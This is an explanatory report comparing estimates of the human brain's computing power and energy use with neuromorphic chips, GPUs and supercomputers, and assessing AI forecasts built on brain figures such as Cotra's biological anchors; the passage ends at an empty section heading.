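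In an analog chip such as Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2, the voltage in a circuit represents the voltage of a neuron. The circuit's physics changes this voltage directly, whereas a digital chip would calculate each step, and the changes happen about 1,000 times faster than in a living neuron. The drawbacks are noise and differences between parts, which also affect Hinton's mortal computers.

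An even less conventional design computes with the timing of signals. NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* describes "race logic", which can find the shortest route on a map. Engineers build a circuit in the shape of the map and make each wire's delay proportional to the length of a road. When they send a signal from the starting point, the delays add up along each path, and the first signal to reach the destination has taken the shortest one. The circuit has no adders and a FLOP/s rating of zero, although an ordinary program would have to add and compare numbers for every road to solve the same problem.

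### What Hala Point's 20 petaops count

Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, is the largest neuromorphic system the company has announced. According to Intel, it has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel also says it can perform up to 20 petaops, or 2e16 operations per second.

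That figure is 20 times Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, but it counts operations on 8-bit whole numbers, and the chips probably skip most of them. According to a footnote to Intel's efficiency figure, the engineers ran a network with 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons on random noise. They had removed 90 percent of the network's weights, and only 10 percent of its neurons were active at a time, so Hala Point had to perform only about one in every 100 of the full network's multiplications.

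Intel separately lists a maximum of 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. Even if each counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, the total is 7.6e14 operations per second, or 26 times less than 20 petaops. Intel doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures are consistent if the 20 petaops include multiplications by zero. If one operation in 100 is real, 20 petaops amounts to 2e14 real operations per second, well within the chips' limit.

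Ordinary chips have such sparse ratings too. Qualcomm (2025) explains that a chip's rating doubles if it can skip two of every four weights. Comparing Hala Point's 20 petaops with a brain estimate that counts only arriving spikes would be a mistake.

### How many Hala Points equal a brain?

The answer depends on which quantity we match.

| Quantity to match | Human brain | One Hala Point | Hala Points needed | Maximum power |
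|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 1.15 billion | 75 | 195 kilowatts |
| Synapses, low estimate | 1e14 | 1.28e11 | 780 | 2 megawatts |
| Synapses, high estimate | 1e15 | 1.28e11 | 7,800 | 20 megawatts |
| Synaptic events per second | 1e13 to 1e15 | 3.8e14 | 0.03 to 2.6 | 70 watts to 7 kilowatts |

Estimates of how many Hala Points would match the brain differ by a factor of up to 300,000. Matching the brain on one quantity also leaves the others far off, partly because Hala Point has about 111 synapses per neuron, while the brain has 1,000 to 10,000. Seventy-five Hala Points would have as many neurons as the brain but at most a tenth as many synapses. On the low estimate, 780 would have enough synapses, but they would have ten times as many neurons as the brain and could handle at least 300 times as many synaptic events per second.

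None of these machines would be equivalent to a brain. Each simulated neuron runs a short program that may leave out processes a real neuron needs, and nobody knows what wiring and weights to load. Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain, but says the system isn't intended for modelling brains.

The table shows that silicon and brains differ in how often they use each synapse. Hala Point can already handle about as many synaptic events per second as a brain with only about 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the synapses, because it uses each one up to 3,000 times a second. In the brain, a spike reaches each synapse 0.1 to 1 times a second. Hala Point is therefore more like the fast hamster brain described earlier than a slow human one.

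Its energy use per event is also fairly close to the brain's. At 2,600 watts and 3.8e14 events per second, each event takes about 7e-12 joules, or 3 to 340 times the brain's figure. Keeping 1e14 synapses in a small space at low power seems harder for engineers than making each event use little energy.

There is little sign of a newer chip that could change these numbers. Mammoth Times (2026) reported that Intel released a Loihi 3 in January 2026 with 8 million neurons and 64 billion synapses per chip. But in July 2026, Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still presented Loihi 2 and Hala Point and did not mention a Loihi 3. The reported synapse count is also inconsistent with the article's description of an eightfold increase over Loihi 2. Each Loihi 2 chip in Hala Point has about 111 million synapses, so 64 billion would be an increase of almost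 600-fold.

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, and uses the brain's 20 watts as his benchmark, according to Peddie (2026) in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*.

### Language models on brain-inspired chips

Abreu and colleagues put a language model with 370 million parameters on 24 Loihi 2 chips, choosing a design that suits the hardware. Nearly all of the model's weights are −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. It also keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of using attention, so long texts don't slow it down.

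The model on Loihi 2 wrote 41.5 tokens per second and used 0.405 joules per token. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, a standard language model with 500 million parameters wrote 13 to 15 tokens per second and used 0.8 to 1.2 joules per token. Loihi 2 was about three times as fast and used about half the energy.

However, the two computers ran different models, and the Jetson's was better. It averaged 51.1 percent on six language tests, against 39.6 percent for the model that Abreu and colleagues adapted for Loihi 2. They also left their model's first and last layers off the Loihi 2 chips, and the last layer would have needed about seven more chips. Small tests can be misleading too. They had estimated 0.059 joules per token from an experiment with a single chip, but the 24-chip system used seven times as much.

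A fairer comparison uses the same model on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips:

| Task | Measure | Loihi 2 (24 chips) | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Tokens per second | 41.5 | 13.5 |
| Writing | Joules per token | 0.405 | 9.8 |
| Reading 16,000 tokens | Tokens per second | 6,632 | 84,600 |
| Reading 16,000 tokens | Joules per token | 0.0037 | 0.0009 |

Loihi 2 used 1/24 as much energy as the H100 to generate text, but four times as much to process a long text. Processing a long text is the kind of dense computation that suits an H100.

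Even the result for writing may be due more to software than to hardware. An H100 can read at least 2e12 bytes per second from its memory, enough to fetch all 370 million weights, at two bytes each, more than 2,500 times a second. It wrote only 13.5 tokens per second, which suggests that it spent nearly all its time on overheads that better programming could remove. A well-tuned H100 might therefore do better at both tasks.

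The model on Loihi 2 also made little use of the chip's main brain-like feature, skipping silent neurons, because only about 10 percent of the multiplications in such a model involve a zero signal. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the model further so that weak signals became exactly zero. This removed 80 percent of the multiplications the chips would perform, and the average test score fell from 41.9 to 39.7 percent. They project that Loihi 2 would generate 224 tokens per second with this version, 5.4 times as many as before.

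The projection assumes that running time falls in proportion to the remaining multiplications, which gives a fivefold speedup, and that lighter traffic between chips provides the rest of the speedup. Nobody has yet measured the projected speedup on the chips. Richter and colleagues also project up to 37 times the throughput of a standard model on the Jetson when reading a 500-token prompt. For an 8,000-token prompt, their numbers give a factor of six.

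NorthPole has the most impressive results on language models. Flickner, Arthur and colleagues (2024) ran a model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced 28,356 tokens per second and used 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. They report 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as a GPU, the type of chip that includes the H100, when the GPU was run for the shortest possible delay. Modha (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, adds that NorthPole's delay was 46.9 times shorter than a GPU's in the range where energy efficiency was high. A GPU can save energy by serving many users together, but it then answers more slowly. The energy comparison uses a GPU run for speed and the delay comparison uses one run for energy efficiency, so the two factors don't apply to the same GPU at the same setting.

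*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger system of 288 cards, with a combined peak of 1.15e17 4-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.7e15 bytes per second. That is 31 operations for each byte the system can read. Nvidia's Rubin chip has about 1,800 dense 4-bit operations per byte, so NorthPole devotes far more of its design to moving data.

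The system's peak rate is still a poor guide to its speed. It can run three copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, with 28 simultaneous users who each get a token every 2.8 milliseconds. Even if each copy serves 28 users, generating their tokens takes only 4.8e14 operations per second, or 0.4 percent of the peak.

### Small tasks and simulated neurons

Neuromorphic chips do best when little is happening most of the time. Riaz gives the example of event cameras, whose pixels respond only when the scene changes. A chip that computes only when a signal arrives suits such a sensor well.

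*Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) tested a small network that listens for faults in machines. Loihi 2 used 0.043 millijoules per sound sample, compared with 5.35 for an Nvidia V100S and 20.2 for an ordinary processor. The V100S used 126 times as much energy as Loihi 2, and the ordinary processor used 474 times as much. These figures cover only dynamic energy, which is the extra energy a chip uses when working, beyond what it uses while idle. The V100S is also far larger than this network needs, since the network fits on a single Loihi 2 chip.

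The gains from brain-inspired hardware vary with the task. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) tested the chip on describing images with as few active elements as possible. Loihi 2 used much less dynamic energy than a GPU, but the GPU was often much faster. *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) looked for defects in metal 3D printing and found no gain over a GPU. It estimated 0.6 microjoules per decision for the GPU, 0.82 for Loihi and 22 for SpiNNaker2, based on the energy per operation rather than direct measurement.

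Results are mixed even for simulating spiking neurons, which should be the ideal task for this hardware. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) simulated the 302-neuron nervous system of a worm. Loihi 2 ran the full model 1,211 times faster than a Jetson running NEURON, a standard simulation program, and used less than 0.05 percent of the energy. But NEURON is a general-purpose program, and the test didn't include a simulator written for GPUs.

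Researchers have made that comparison for SpiNNaker, using a model of about a square millimetre of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* describes a first attempt, in which SpiNNaker ran 20 times slower than real time and used 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event. A conventional computing cluster ran three times slower than real time and used 5.8 microjoules per event. In *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, Knight and Nowotny (2018) then ran the model on GPUs, some of which were faster and used less energy than both the cluster and SpiNNaker. *Benchmarking Highly Parallel Hardware for Spiking Neural Networks in Robotics* notes that the GPU simulation was about as accurate as the cluster's.

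A later team ran the same model on SpiNNaker in real time, 20 times faster than before, by making better use of the same kind of chip. These comparisons therefore partly measure how much work has gone into the software. The figure of 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event is at least 3 million times what the brain uses, so copying the brain's way of sending signals doesn't guarantee its efficiency.

### Are spikes the brain's advantage?

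The successes show that a FLOP/s rating can greatly understate what a chip can do. Loihi 2 has no floating-point circuits, so its rating is zero, but it does the sound-monitoring task with far less energy than a V100S, which is rated above 1e14 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain already counts only the spikes that arrive, so this is no reason to change it. But a chip that skips silent neurons can do the same work as a dense chip with a much lower peak rate.

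The disappointing results are harder to interpret. One possibility is that spikes contribute little to the brain's advantage. This is supported by NorthPole, which has some of the largest gains on language models even though it doesn't use spikes. Its gains probably come from using low precision and keeping memory next to arithmetic. Engineers can do both in chips that don't resemble a brain.

Another possibility is that the hardware is good but nobody has found the right programs for it. Developers designed today's language models for GPUs, which would explain why few of their signals are zero. Richter and colleagues removed about four-fifths of the multiplications with a fairly short period of extra training, which suggests that models designed from the start to keep most signals at zero could need even fewer. A neuron in the brain fires in only one of every 1,000 to 10,000 milliseconds,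 and a model that worked well with so little activity would be good evidence for this explanation.

Both explanations may be partly right, but both leave out the brain's huge number of synapses. A chip with room for only 1e8 synapses can't save energy by leaving 1e14 of them mostly silent. Failures on current chips are therefore weak evidence about the brain, which combines sparse activity with far more memory than any of these systems has.

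### Chips with living neurons

Some companies use real neurons instead of imitating them. In 2022, researchers at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, and their colleagues reported that they had grown about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrical pulses encoded the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. Rallies became longer within minutes.

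Hon Weng Chong, the company's chief executive, told Thought Economics that people who ask how his system compares with an Nvidia GPU in FLOPS are "asking the wrong question". He would rather ask what goes in, what should come out, and how intelligently the system gets from one to the other.

He is right that the device has no meaningful rating, since nobody can give it numbers to multiply. Estimates of its equivalent in FLOP/s also differ enormously. If each cell had as many synapses as a neuron in the brain and fired as often, the cells would together handle between 8e7 and 8e9 synaptic events per second. But a simple program can play Pong with a few hundred operations per second by comparing the heights of the ball and paddle in each frame.

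A customer choosing between a dish of neurons and a GPU can still reasonably ask how many FLOP/s the GPU would need to do the same job. Pong needs so few that neither the GPU nor the neurons would be worth buying for it. Living neurons would need some other advantage, such as learning a new task in fewer attempts than a program. Researchers could test that by giving the neurons and a program the same unfamiliar game and counting the attempts each takes to reach a given score.

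## Which popular comparisons mislead, and where do they go wrong?

The six popular brain comparisons below all start from a real figure or a sensible idea, and most need only a small correction to become true.

### A supercomputer "as powerful as the brain"

According to NIST, the human brain can perform "the equivalent of an exaflop", or 1e18 operations per second, on 20 watts, while the supercomputer Frontier needs 20 megawatts to do the same. A reader could easily conclude that Frontier is about as powerful as one brain.

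The figure for Frontier was measured, while the figure for the brain is an estimate. Popular Science's *The new Frontier supercomputer will be the fastest in the world* gives 1.1e18 FLOP/s achieved, out of a theoretical peak of 2e18. When a reader asked how the brain's figure had been measured, the article's author, Advait Madhavan, cited the list of estimates in the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap, described the calculations as "back of the envelope" and put them all between 1e15 and 1e18. But that list also includes Thagard's 1e23 and Tuszynski's 1e28. Frontier's achieved rate is a million times the lowest estimate that AI Impacts collected and about a nine-billionth of the highest, so whether it passes the brain depends on which estimate is used.

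Western Sydney University's press release *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built* gives two very different figures for the brain. It describes DeepSouth, a neuromorphic machine designed for 2.28e14 synaptic operations per second, as "rivalling the estimated rate of operations in the human brain", but later puts the brain at an exaflop, about 4,400 times more. Both can be right only if each synaptic operation equals about 4,400 FLOP, and Carlsmith's range is 1 to 100. Scientific American puts the human brain at about one simple mathematical operation per second, which is roughly how fast a person can do arithmetic on request.

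The evidence supports a narrower claim for each machine. DeepSouth's design rate is within the usual range of estimates for the rate of synaptic events in the brain. Frontier performs about a thousand times the FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the brain's tasks, but nobody has a program that would make it do all those tasks.

### Forty minutes for one second

In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used the K computer, then one of the world's fastest, to simulate a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes this as 1 percent of the brain's network and reports that simulating one second of its activity took 40 minutes. TOP500's *An 83,000-Processor Supercomputer Can Only Match 1% of Your Brain*, a reprint of a Gizmodo article, treats the result as a measure of how far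 computers lag behind brains and suggests that it should calm fears of a coming "Singularity".

Scaling up the K computer's brain simulation gives a misleading figure of 2.5e21 FLOP/s for the brain. The calculation multiplies the computer's speed, about 1.05e16 FLOP/s, by 2,400 because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time, and by 100 because the simulated network was a hundredth of the brain's size.

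This calculation assumes that the simulation needed every FLOP the machine could perform. In 40 minutes, the K computer could perform 2.5e19 FLOP. Even if every synapse received 10 spikes during the simulated second, there were only about 1e14 synaptic events, which leaves 240,000 FLOP for each. Since 100 FLOP per event would be a generous estimate, nearly all of the machine's capacity must have been idle or used for something else, such as finding and moving data.

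A later simulation on the same machine confirms that the slowdown depends on the program and the model. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes a model with 68 billion neurons, 39 times as many as the earlier simulation, that ran only 578 times slower than real time. The software divides the network into tiles that exchange spikes only with nearby tiles, which suits the cerebellum because most of its connections are short. The comparison isn't exact, since most neurons in the cerebellum have very few incoming synapses and this model did not include learning.

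The K computer's memory probably limited the 2013 simulation to 1 percent of the brain. The simulation used about 1 petabyte of the machine's 1.26 petabytes. RIKEN's *A path to faster large-scale brain simulations* (2018), which describes a new algorithm for such simulations, also names memory as one of the major challenges.

RIKEN stated in its original announcement that the neurons were randomly connected and that the purpose was to test the software and the machine. An accurate headline would report that a program ran a randomly connected network, with 2 percent of the brain's neurons and 1 to 10 percent of its synapses, 2,400 times slower than real time.

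### Twenty watts against a gigawatt

Texas A&M (2025) quotes one of its researchers comparing data centres with the brain: "That's 1 billion watts compared to just 20." Both figures are reasonable, but 50 million brains also use a gigawatt, and a data centre that size can serve millions of people.

A fairer comparison uses the energy per task. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates for AI systems and adjusts them to include whole servers and the data centre's cooling, but not training. The table converts three of these adjusted estimates into how long the same energy would power a person's brain, at 20 watts, or whole body at rest, at about 100 watts.

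| Task | Energy used by the AI | Brain alone | Whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 watt-hours | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with a long chain of reasoning | 4.7 watt-hours | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 watt-hours | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

A short AI answer uses 0.34 watt-hours, so a gigawatt is enough for almost 3 billion of them an hour. A person needs about 100 seconds to speak a 300-token answer, and the brain uses 0.56 watt-hours in that time, somewhat more than the AI. Typing the answer would take several minutes, so the brain would use even more energy. For the coding task, the AI uses less energy than the brain only if a programmer would need more than 7.5 hours.

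These values are rough. The values for reasoning answers range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten estimates behind the middle value come from one modelling study. The values also depend on what is counted. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.10 if they counted only the active AI chips. Similarly, the figure for a person depends on whether we count the energy used by the brain alone or by the whole body.

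Comparing energy per token gives much the same result. In *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) assumes that people converse at 100 to 300 words per minute, with two tokens per word. A 20-watt brain would then use 2 to 6 joules per token, and language models on an ordinary Nvidia chip used a similar amount or less. But Olin-Ammentorp adds that people do work that isn't counted in a chatbot's energy figure. For example, a driver who hears a rumble from one wheel has to pick it out from everything else on the road before they can ask a chatbot about it.

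Another version of the comparison sets the energy used to train a model against the energy a person uses to answer one question. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this unfair in February 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. He said that training a human takes "like, 20 years of life", plus all the food (Fortune, 2026).

Altman is right that this comparison mixes training with running, but counting training on both sides doesn't make it negligible for AI. A person using 100 watts consumes 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. If training a model took 300 gigawatt-hours, that would equal the energy about 17,000 people use in their first 20 years. Spread over a trillion answers, it would add 0.3 watt-hours to each and nearly double the energy per short answer. A person's brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in those 20 years. Spread over a career of 80,000 hours, that adds 44 watt-hours to the 20 that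 the brain uses in each hour of work.

Leaving out training, current AI services use about as much energy to write a short answer as a brain uses in a minute, so the brain's 20-watt power use does not make it millions of times more efficient than AI.

### 6.24 exaFLOPS from stored information

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* derives a computing rate from an estimate of how much the brain can store:

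FLOP/s = stored bits ÷ (3 × bits per number × time to go through the memory)

The formula divides by 3 because each operation reads two numbers and writes one. With 7.48e18 bytes of storage, 64-bit numbers and 50 milliseconds, the result is about 6.24e18 FLOP/s, or 6.24 exaFLOPS.

The formula gives absurd results for ordinary hardware. With 16-bit numbers and the same 50 milliseconds, a Rubin chip's 288 gigabytes of memory would translate to about 1e12 FLOP/s, which is 4,000 times less than the chip's rating. A 4,096-gigabyte flash card would come out at 1.4e13 FLOP/s, although it does no arithmetic. Storage capacity doesn't determine how often a device uses its stored data, or whether it calculates anything with that data.

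The storage estimate is also far too high. It assumes that neurons can distinguish spike times that differ by the Planck time, 5.4e-44 seconds, often described as the shortest physically meaningful interval. Specifying a time within one second to that precision takes 144 bits, compared with 17 bits at the ten-microsecond precision of an owl's hearing. Noise would obscure the other 127 bits. The paper's more conservative storage estimate, which still assumes Planck-time precision, is 8.24e15 bytes, and the same formula converts that to only 6.9e15 FLOP/s.

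The paper's second method is easier to correct. It counts 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, about one per synapse, and multiplies by 86 billion neurons. But it assumes every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, which gives up to 1.72e18 FLOP/s. At a more realistic 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same method gives 8.6e12 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s. The paper acknowledges that FLOP/s is a poor measure for the brain and that researchers need a new one.

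### "Each synapse is both a FLOP and a weight"

The programmer George Hotz describes a neuron as an accumulator and a synapse as a multiplier. He multiplies 1e14 synapses by a maximum firing rate of 200 spikes per second to get 2e16 FLOP/s, then triples this to allow for learning. He also considers memory bandwidth, which many such estimates leave out. He calculates that limited bandwidth would keep an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 3.12e14 FLOP/s, to about 1e12 FLOP/s, so matching one brain would take 40,000 chips and 16 megawatts.

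The slogan equates a synapse, which can store a weight for years, with a FLOP, which happens once. The number of FLOP/s therefore depends on how often each synapse is active. Hotz uses the maximum rate, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to average even 2 spikes per second. Olin-Ammentorp uses an average of 0.7, which would reduce Hotz's figure from 2e16 to 7e13 FLOP/s. Hotz's figure does fit a dense program with a time-step of 5 milliseconds.

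The other half of the slogan, 200 terabytes, is easier to defend, although Hotz allows 16 bits per weight and rat synapses seem to store only 4 or 5. At that precision, the weights would take up about 60 terabytes.

A more accurate slogan would be that, in the simplest models, each synapse is a weight and each spike that reaches it counts as one FLOP. With Hotz's figure of 1e14 synapses, that gives 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, not counting learning. The total would be higher if synapses do more than these models assume.

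### AI "more powerful than the human brain"

In June 2025, a New York Times social media post said that Meta's planned AI lab would pursue a hypothetical system that "exceeds the powers of the human brain". In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist Burnett (2025) calls the phrase "functionally meaningless" because "powerful" could mean almost anything. If it refers to watts, any large AI system is already more powerful than a brain, but using more power is not much of an achievement. If it means being smarter or able to do more, there is no agreed way to measure that.

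The New York Times' *Meta Is Building a Superintelligence Lab. What Is That?* calls superintelligence a loosely defined term but explains it as a machine more powerful than the human brain. Fortune (2025), reporting on Meta's plans, defines it as AI that could surpass the collective intelligence of humanity. If matching one brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s, matching 8 billion brains takes 8e24 FLOP/s, so the two definitions could differ by a factor of 8 billion.

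Burnett is right about the phrase, but the idea behind it can be tested once someone names the tasks. For example, AI has overtaken individual physicists at the calculations in TheoPhysEval, but it has not yet overtaken professionals at the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index. A better report would say that Meta wants to build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks. It would also specify which tasks, and whether "people" means a typical person, the best expert or everyone together.

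### What a comparison has to state

A sound comparison between a machine and a brain has to state six things:

- The task, including the deadline and the standard of quality. Cost per token is not enough. In one test in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026), a 4-bit model used less energy per token than the 8-bit version but more per completed task.
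- The level of description, meaning whether the machine only has to get the right results or must also reproduce neurons, synapses or molecules.
- The precision of the arithmetic. Frontier achieved its 1.1e18 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, but 61 of Nvidia's B200 chips have the same peak rate at 4 bits.
- Whether each figure is a rate or a total, such as watts or watt-hours, and whether a rate is the peak or what the machine achieves.
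- Whether the figures cover running, training or both, with the same choice for the machine and the person.
- How many users the machine serves at once, and how many people would be needed to do the same work.

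## Do forecasts that rest on brain figures survive these problems?

Forecasters use brain figures to predict when machines will match people, how much compute it will take to train such a machine, and how many machine minds the world's chips could run. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is an estimate of the compute sufficient to run the right program. None of these forecasts needs exactly that quantity, so each requires further assumptions.

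### Waiting for fast enough hardware

The simplest forecasting method is to estimate when computers will perform as many operations per second as the brain. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate 1e13 operations per second for the whole brain. In 1988 he predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and that AI would match people around the same time. Ray Kurzweil estimated 2e16 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023.

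Large errors in the brain figure have little effect on the dates this method gives. Kurzweil's figure is 2,000 times Moravec's, but if computers become 1,000 times faster every decade, the higher figure delays the forecast date by only 11 years.

Supercomputers passed 1e13 FLOP/s before 2010, but AI didn't match people. Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too optimistic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming chip in 2023, performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s, about 240 times less than he expected, though the gap is smaller at lower precision.

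More seriously, neither forecast allowed for training. Moravec's 1e13 FLOP/s may have been enough to run a useful AI system, since DeepSeek-V3.2 needs only 3.7e12 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens per second. But training Kimi K2 took about 3e24 FLOP, which would take a machine with 1e13 FLOP/s 9,500 years. To predict a date, Moravec needed to know how much compute it would take to find the program as well as to run it, and the compute needed to find it can't be estimated from the retina.

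### From running a brain to training one

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the missing training compute, using a method that became known as "biological anchors". As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she began with the brain's running compute and estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network that runs on a similar amount. She then forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce this requirement, and how quickly cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make it affordable.

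Cotra didn't know which comparison with biology was right, so she averaged several, which she called anchors, and gave more weight to those she found more plausible. Some anchors assume a network about as large as the brain, but differ in whether it has to learn from tasks that last seconds or years. Another counts all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution, which comes to more than 1e40 FLOP. The "lifetime anchor" starts with the 1e24 FLOP that a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would do in 30 years, and multiplies it by about 1,000 because AI training may be less efficient than human learning. Cotra gave this anchor only 5 percent of the weight.

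She estimated a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra's forecast needs a brain figure that describes a network known training methods could produce. Carlsmith's figure covers any program, including ones that no known method would find. Cotra therefore had to use her own judgment to estimate how much more compute a trained network would need, since she couldn't derive it from neuroscience.

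### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that such forecasts can't work. In his view, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the broad abilities of a person, depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph. The brain is only one example of how much computing power a mind needs, and evolution built it with methods very different from an engineer's.

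He points out that the brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he thinks the same is true of computation. He also expects a well-designed mind to need fewer operations than a brain, because a chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while neurons can perform perhaps 100 or 200.

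Cotra partly answered this objection in her original report. She argued that her estimate is useful even if AI arrives by another route, because by the time training a brain-sized network is affordable, someone will probably have done it or found a cheaper way to build AI. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, made this argument the main point of his reply. He treats the estimate as a soft upper bound on how long AI will take, not as a prediction of the exact year.

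This is a good reply to the 20-watt analogy. Nobody has a method for turning 20 watts into AGI, so being able to supply 20 watts doesn't set a latest date for AGI's arrival. Cotra did have a method in mind, training a very large network. An upper bound also fits what Carlsmith estimated, because compute that is enough remains enough if someone later finds a program that needs less.

The bound holds only if the training method works, and Yudkowsky doubted it would. He expected that a GPT-style language model, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. So far the evidence is against him. In his follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that developers have not yet changed their approach in the way Yudkowsky expected. They have added long chains of reasoning since 2024, but Alexander considers this too small a change to count.

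Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that every forecast puts AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median around 2050, fits it suspiciously well. Karnofsky answered that people using the same report, including him, had reached different dates. His own median was 40 years away, while some people he knew had medians of 15 years or less. The method can therefore produce dates other than 30 years away, but the answer depends heavily on personal judgement.

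### Should the figure be higher or lower?

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, uses compute to predict which jobs AI can do. Investment buys chips and research, which allow AI to automate more tasks, and the resulting growth allows more investment. The model estimates the compute needed to run AI on the hardest tasks by multiplying Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s by 10 to 100, because the brain is supposedly very efficient.

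In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, objects to a similar step in Cotra's lifetime anchor. He argues that her factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. She included the factor partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. But Carlsmith's figure already allows for the difference between neurons and chips, because he had converted synapses into FLOP.

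Byrnes illustrates this with energy. Suppose a computer needs 200 kilowatts to perform 1e15 FLOP/s. That is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would make no sense to multiply the 200 kilowatts by another 1,000 on the grounds that machines use more energy than living things, because the 200 kilowatts already describe a machine. (Current AI chips need far less than 200 kilowatts, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

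The same objection applies to GATE if its adjustment is meant to account for chips being worse than neurons. If the adjustment is meant to account for AI programs being worse than the brain's methods, it doesn't double-count, because Carlsmith assumed the right software. But then it should be based on evidence about programs, and today's language models already do some expert work with far less than 1e15 FLOP/s.

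Byrnes thinks the figure should be lower. In his 2021 post, he used 1e15 FLOP per second as the starting point for a machine that learns the way a brain does. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning method very different from today's neural networks, and that people will eventually understand it. Programmers could then write the method directly instead of simulating neurons.

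By 2023 Byrnes had lowered the figure, and *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* calls 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. He gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as good at science as the great mathematician John von Neumann. In a later update he compared simulating neurons with emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A nearly perfect emulator struggled on a 3,000-megahertz PC, but less exact ones had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

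The analogy supports a large reduction, but not a specific figure. Byrnes suggests a factor of about 100 and admits that he doesn't justify it. He also raised his upper estimate of the information an adult brain stores from about 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes would not fit in the chip's own memory, but Byrnes stands by his conclusion.

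Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median of 3e17 FLOP/s for an AGI five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. Byrnes suspects that many of the forecasters assume better algorithms won't arrive first.

GATE and Byrnes don't necessarily contradict each other. GATE models the economy, so its figure should be the compute used by the systems companies run, including early, inefficient ones. Byrnes estimates the compute a program would need after people had spent about three years improving it. If the first AGI needed 1e17 FLOP/s and the requirement fell 3-fold per year, it would reach 1e14 in a little over six years.

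### How many minds could the world's chips run?

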